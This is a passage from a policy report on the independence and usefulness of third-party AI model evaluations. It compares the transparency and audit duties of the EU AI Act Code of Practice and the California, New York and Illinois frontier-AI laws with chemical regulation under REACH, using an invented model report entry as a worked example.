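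Bak-Coleman's best example comes from METR's work at Anthropic. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the correct answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman links to METR's disclosures as his source, so the general duty to disclose seems to have revealed the job discussions that the specific question missed. A checklist that asks about recent and prospective jobs would be more reliable than one that depends on evaluators to volunteer this information.

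He also objects that section 2.2 doesn't prohibit control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prevent the assessment. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Unlike the usual bias, the bias from a rival's stake could encourage harsh findings as well as lenient ones.

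### Whether access produces evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection to embedded evaluators. An evaluator may work in a company's offices for months without learning anything that would change an outsider's mind. Access becomes evidence only if the evaluator uses it to test something specific and can report enough of the result.

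METR's work at Anthropic supports this objection but also shows its limit. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access, but the public received METR's conclusions without most of the evidence behind them. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. For those readers, the investigation works as a detailed attestation. Although access isn't sufficient, it is necessary for checking claims about a company's internal research. Nobody without it could have found that Anthropic's private estimate was so close to its threshold.

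Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests connecting the two by having the developer state its safety claims and the evaluator try to verify or falsify each one. Readers could then see which claims the evaluator had tested, which would make it harder to turn a long visit into a vague endorsement. The developer would still choose the claims, so evaluators would also need to say which important ones were missing.

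Good evidence also has to reach someone who will act on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 findings about advanced models, including 211 adverse results that might indicate a safety hazard. The researchers judged that 179 of these met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard.

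This is weaker evidence of inaction than it appears. The researchers counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it to the finding, so the 154 would include cases where a company fixed the problem quietly or replaced the model a month later. Some of the reports appeared as late as August 2026, which left little time to respond. Casper has also campaigned for stronger outside evaluation and signed the forum's open letter.

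The figure is better evidence that outsiders can't check whether companies respond. An evaluator who reports a fault can usually find no public record that anyone corrected it. The PCAOB's inspections of auditors at least lead to published findings and possible sanctions. Governments seem to have done little to fill the gap. The Belfer study found a documented policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those responses involved binding action. The study recommends formal rules for access, response and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as drugs and finance. As an easier first step, each model report could list the outside findings on the previous model and what the developer did about them.

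### Whom the evaluators depend on

An evaluator can refuse fees and still not be fully independent. METR, for example, is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But AI companies give it access to their models and free computing credits, which it also uses for its own research. METR has acknowledged that such benefits encourage a cordial relationship with the companies, according to NPR. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some of the people who worked on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

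Commercial evaluators have more obvious problems. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn that small firms may come to rely on regular contracts from one developer. They compare the risk to the case of Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron's accounts while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud. Accenture's position at Anthropic is structurally similar, although nobody has shown that it has affected Accenture's work.

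Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has evaluated AI for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. A rule that excluded everyone with a past connection to a developer might leave too few competent evaluators. Requiring evaluators to disclose recent jobs and current discussions about new ones would be much less restrictive.

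The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit evaluators and fund their work, so that evaluations no longer rely on evaluators the developer has selected. This would deal with the problem of fees, and probably with the fear of losing a contract after an unfavourable report. It would not by itself deal with METR's problem, because a developer that can refuse access can still choose which evaluators see its records. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement for outside evaluation would change this.

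## What AI laws and codes require

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have laws that require AI developers to report on their models' most serious risks. The EU's rules come closest to requiring a report that a third party could assess, but that report goes to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary. The state laws focus on what developers publish and require much less detail.

### The EU's Model Report

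The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced models on the market. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. The Code is voluntary, and developers may comply by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the Act.

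A developer that signs the Code must write a Safety and Security Model Report before releasing a model. The report must give all test results relevant to the model's systemic risks. For each test, the developer must describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compare the scores with scores from people (where that applies), other versions of the model and other settings. It must also justify its view that the risks are acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. STREAM has a similar criterion, which none of the tests in the three reports from spring 2025 met.

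The developer must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the regulator asks. The samples are meant "to facilitate independent interpretation of the model evaluation results", which is the closest wording in these AI rules to the REACH definition of a robust study summary.

For its most capable models, the developer must normally update the report at least every six months. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

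The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in an online copy from the Future of Life Institute, also requires developers to keep a detailed description of their tests, including the results, for at least ten years after release and to give it to the regulator on request. A description contains less than the evaluation record itself. The Code mentions releasing test data and code securely to the regulator only as one of several ways to show that a result is reproducible.

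### Who receives the report and who checks it

The regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, receives the Model Report without redactions, except any that national security laws require. The report is due by the day of release, but the AI Office can give a developer it considers to be acting in good faith up to 15 more business days. In the meantime, the developer sends an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model. This doesn't have to include the full test results, so the AI Office may not receive them until three weeks after release. The reporting rules don't require the developer to wait for the AI Office to approve the report before releasing the model.

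Developers must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the developer may remove sensitive commercial information. Developers don't have to publish one for a model that qualifies as at least as safe as an earlier model. Under REACH, by contrast, ECHA normally publishes study summaries, so university scientists may get more detail about a chemical's animal tests than about an AI model's evaluations.

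The Code also requires tests by external evaluators who do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in their management. It suggests that most tests need at least 20 business days, and AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, gives the same period. A developer may do without external evaluators only if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one, or if the developer searched early and found no one qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

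The European Commission's power to demand more comes from the AI Act itself, so it also covers developers that haven't signed the Code. *Article 91* lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model itself. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run these tests and may request access to the model, including its source code.

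*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can impose the fine if a developer intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, or refuses access to the model. A Model Report that lacks detail is harder to punish because the Code is voluntary. The Commission would have to show that the developer had broken the Act, or send a formal request and receive an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

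### An invented entry that might comply

Suppose a developer tests Model P on 150 questions about laboratory work with viruses. The model scores 40% and a group of virologists averages 46%, so the developer concludes that the model is weaker than the experts. The table compares an invented entry with Measure 7.3, the part of the Code that covers test results.

| What Measure 7.3 requires | Entry in the Model Report | What a reader still can't tell |
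|---|---|---|
| How the developer ran the test | "We ran the test on the final model in our standard environment." | Whether earlier runs scored higher and the developer dismissed them as practice |
| The tasks | "150 written questions on laboratory work with viruses." | Who wrote the questions, and whether any were in the training data |
| The scoring | "An AI model graded the answers against an expert answer key." | How often the grader was wrong |
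| The elicitation | "We tried several prompts and gave the model tools." | Which prompts and tools, and how hard the team tried |
| Comparison with people | "Virologists averaged 46%." | How many there were, and how much time they had |
| Random samples | Five questions with the model's answers | Whether the other 145 answers are similar |

Each line of the entry meets a requirement, because Measure 7.3 calls for descriptions but doesn't specify how detailed they must be. The AI Office might still reject the entry, because signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose and to give more detail when the risk is greater. But the developer could argue that it had supplied every item on the list.

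Five samples are too few to catch a common grading error. Suppose the grader marked 15 of the 150 answers wrong when they were right. The true score would be 50%, which is above the virologists' average and reverses the developer's conclusion. There is about a 59% chance that five samples would include none of those 15 answers, compared with about 3% for 30 samples. Even if the samples included one, the text mentions only inputs and outputs, so the developer could leave out the grader's mark.

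The AI Office could fix these problems by asking for more samples, the grader's marks and the dropped prompts. An outside virologist could not do so, and might see only a published sentence such as "Model P performed below expert level on biological tests, and we consider the risk acceptable with our safeguards."

### California, New York and Illinois

*California SB 53* (2025), whose stated aim is "to create more transparency", requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model (one of the most advanced). The report must give the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and say whether outside evaluators took part. They may put all this in an ordinary system card.

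An entry for Model P could therefore read, "We assessed biological risks under our safety framework. The model did not reach our threshold. An outside evaluator took part." This entry seems to cover a summary, a result and the evaluator's involvement, but it contains no score, no question and none of the evaluator's conclusions. It is hardly more informative than the sentence about rats at the start of this report.

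Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this public report with the EU's approach, in which developers report directly to regulators. Anyone can read a published report, but developers will leave out more if they know that competitors and attackers can read it too. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law lets developers redact their safety frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

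The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. For a developer with revenue above $500 million, that is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty alone gives such a company little reason to write a better report, although a public finding that it broke the law might harm it much more.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that neither law requires developers to have their compliance independently audited. A draft of SB 53 described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have required annual outside audits, but the final law left them out. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

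Illinois has since required independent audits through SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance annually (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

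According to *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, a law firm's account from before the governor signed the bill, Illinois auditors must evaluate whether a developer follows its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The developer publishes a summary of the audit and gives regulators a redacted version. Under these requirements, an auditor could confirm that the developer ran every test its framework called for without assessing whether the tests were any good. GLP inspectors don't judge a study's design either, but they can leave that to a regulator, which an Illinois auditor can't do.

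Illinois requires transparency reports much like California's. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the law encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practice in what they disclose. The three-sentence entry for Model P might therefore comply, as might a report that met every STREAM criterion. Developers must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Although these are only summaries, they are useful because a model can cause harm before its release.

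As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and another California bill, AB 1405, would have created a public register of AI auditors. Neither bill specified what a report on a model must contain.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Breaking it may embarrass a developer but is not illegal, and regulators cannot use it to demand records. The accord may still have had some effect, since OpenAI presented its embedded assessors as part of its commitments under it.

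### How the rules compare with REACH

REACH defines how much a summary must contain, provides a template for writing it and includes a power to request the full study. The table shows which of these three features the AI rules have.

| Rules | How much detail | Set template | Who receives more than the public | Power to demand the full record | Required outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH | Enough for an independent assessment | Yes | ECHA | Yes | ECHA examines some registrations |
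| EU AI Act and Code | All relevant results, descriptions of each test and five random samples | No, only a list of contents | The AI Office, almost unredacted | Yes, including access to the model | External evaluators, with two exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Summaries and results | No | The state receives reports of safety incidents | Probably only through an investigation or lawsuit | None |
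| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | No | Similar to California | Probably only through an investigation or lawsuit | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Summaries and results | No | State agencies, through summaries and redacted audits | Probably only through an investigation or lawsuit | Annual compliance audit from 2028 |
| White House accord | No legal duty | No | No legal duty | No | No legal duty |

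Of the three parts, the EU has the power to demand the record in full and a fair version of the definition. It goes further than REACH in one respect, because the Commission can test the model itself, whereas ECHA can't easily repeat a rat study. The most obvious gap is the template. If every developer had been required to fill in a field for answer format, readers could have seen at once that OpenAI and Anthropic had used different versions of the virology test.

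The state laws have none of these three features in a strong form, but they apply widely. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their most advanced models in those states anyway.

### For and against detailed duties

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for the largest companies. The lead drafters of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The Code also allows smaller companies to give less detail. But the drafters warned that the chapter's scope could grow. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and estimates suggest that hundreds of models will pass that mark within a few years. Requiring a full Model Report for each would be hard to justify if most were far behind the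 leading models.

A better objection is that test methods are immature. OECD guidelines for toxicity tests existed long before REACH, but no government has agreed on how to test whether a model can help with a biological weapon. A law that prescribed one benchmark might soon require a useless test. The Code avoids this by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods, which it defines as going beyond best practice. This wording won't go out of date, but a developer and the AI Office could disagree for months about what it means.

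This is a good reason not to prescribe tests, but a weaker reason not to prescribe what developers report about them. The number of questions, the number of runs and the grader's error rate will matter whichever benchmark a developer uses. A fixed list would also be easier to enforce, because a regulator can point to a missing error rate, whereas a developer can defend almost any paragraph as a "summary".

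The need for secrecy is a serious problem for public reports, but the EU mostly solves it by having a full report for the regulator and a summary for everyone else. Outsiders then have to trust the AI Office to read the full reports carefully and act on them, and the office needs staff to do that. In the statement published with the chapter, its drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

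Critics of the lighter approach doubt that disclosure is enough. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten governance principles and found only partial or vague alignment. The result depends partly on the choice of principles, but the criticism fits the three-sentence entry for Model P well. Disclosure works best when somebody can use it to prove the company wrong, and that entry contains almost nothing to test.

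### Enforcement so far

None of these rules has much of an enforcement record yet. The EU's duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect by December 2026.

It is unclear how strictly regulators will interpret the vaguer terms. For the EU, the most informative early case would be a request under Article 91 for every answer and every run behind one reassuring score. If the developer could not produce them, that would show that five samples and a written description are a poor substitute for the full record.
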